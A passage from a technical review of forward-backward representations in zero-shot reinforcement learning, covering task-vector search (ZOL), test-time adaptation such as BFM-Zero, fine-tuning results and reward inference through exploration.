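Even when the environment stays the same, FB's task vector may not select the best policy FB has learned. FB computes the vector by averaging over the data, so densely recorded regions dominate it. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a ring where most of the data lay near the inner edge. FB's task vectors gave blurred versions of rewards shaped like a square, a cross and two circles, while the paper's search for better vectors recovered the shapes.

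The search, called ZOL, estimates how much more often a policy would visit each recorded state than the data do. Averaging FB's prediction over starting states s₀ gives this ratio:

w_z(x) = (1−γ) · E[F(s₀, a₀, z)]ᵀB(x), with a₀ = π_z(s₀).

The estimated return is the average of w_z(x) · (r(x) − r̄) over the data, where r̄ is the mean reward. ZOL starts from FB's task vector and changes z step by step to raise this estimate. It keeps the ratios w_z(x) positive and penalises extreme ratios and large departures from the starting vector.

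Without these safeguards, the estimate is FB's value for the policy multiplied by 1−γ, apart from subtracting r̄. This is a weakness because Farebrother and colleagues found that searching with FB's values made the agent worse on average. ZOL's gains may therefore depend on limiting the search, and Asadulaev and colleagues did find that fewer search steps worked better.

On 16 ExORL tasks, ZOL raised FB's average return from 592.5 to 627.2, or about 6%. Asadulaev and colleagues also report a 10% gain, but this averages the percentage gains on each task, so a rise from 125 to 190 on Cheetah's running task counts as 52%. On OGBench, average success rose only from 45% to 47%. ZOL needs scored samples from the dataset and examples of starting states, but no new interaction. It leaves the networks unchanged but runs an optimisation for every reward, which goes beyond the "elementary computations"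 that strict zero-shot RL allows.

Testing policies in the environment provides information that FB's own estimates lack. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) uses these tests to search for better task vectors and reports improvements of 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes. The same kind of search can compensate for changed dynamics. In *BFM-Zero* (2025), a humanoid robot carrying an extra 4 kg lost its balance and collided with its surroundings within five seconds when standing on one leg. After a search for a better task vector, it balanced for more than 15 seconds, with no change to the networks. These methods need trial runs with reward measurements, so they are fast adaptation rather than zero-shot control.

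Updating the networks themselves through further training has worked less well. Jeen pretrained models on a small random dataset and then continued training on the full RND data. After 250,000 steps, these models were no better than models trained from scratch. Another 250,000 transitions of online training did not consistently improve pretrained models either.

*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* considers an agent that is not told the reward and has to infer it by acting. This setting is the furthest from zero-shot, even if the networks stay fixed, because the agent must gather the task information that a zero-shot agent is given. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, each observed reward gives one equation for the d unknown weights. Determining a 50-dimensional task vector therefore takes at least 50 observations with linearly independent features,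 and more if the measurements are noisy. The agent also has to reweight the observations or fit the reward by regression, because its own policy determines which states it sees. If the reward is sparse, the agent learns little at first because every reward it observes is zero until it reaches a rewarded state.
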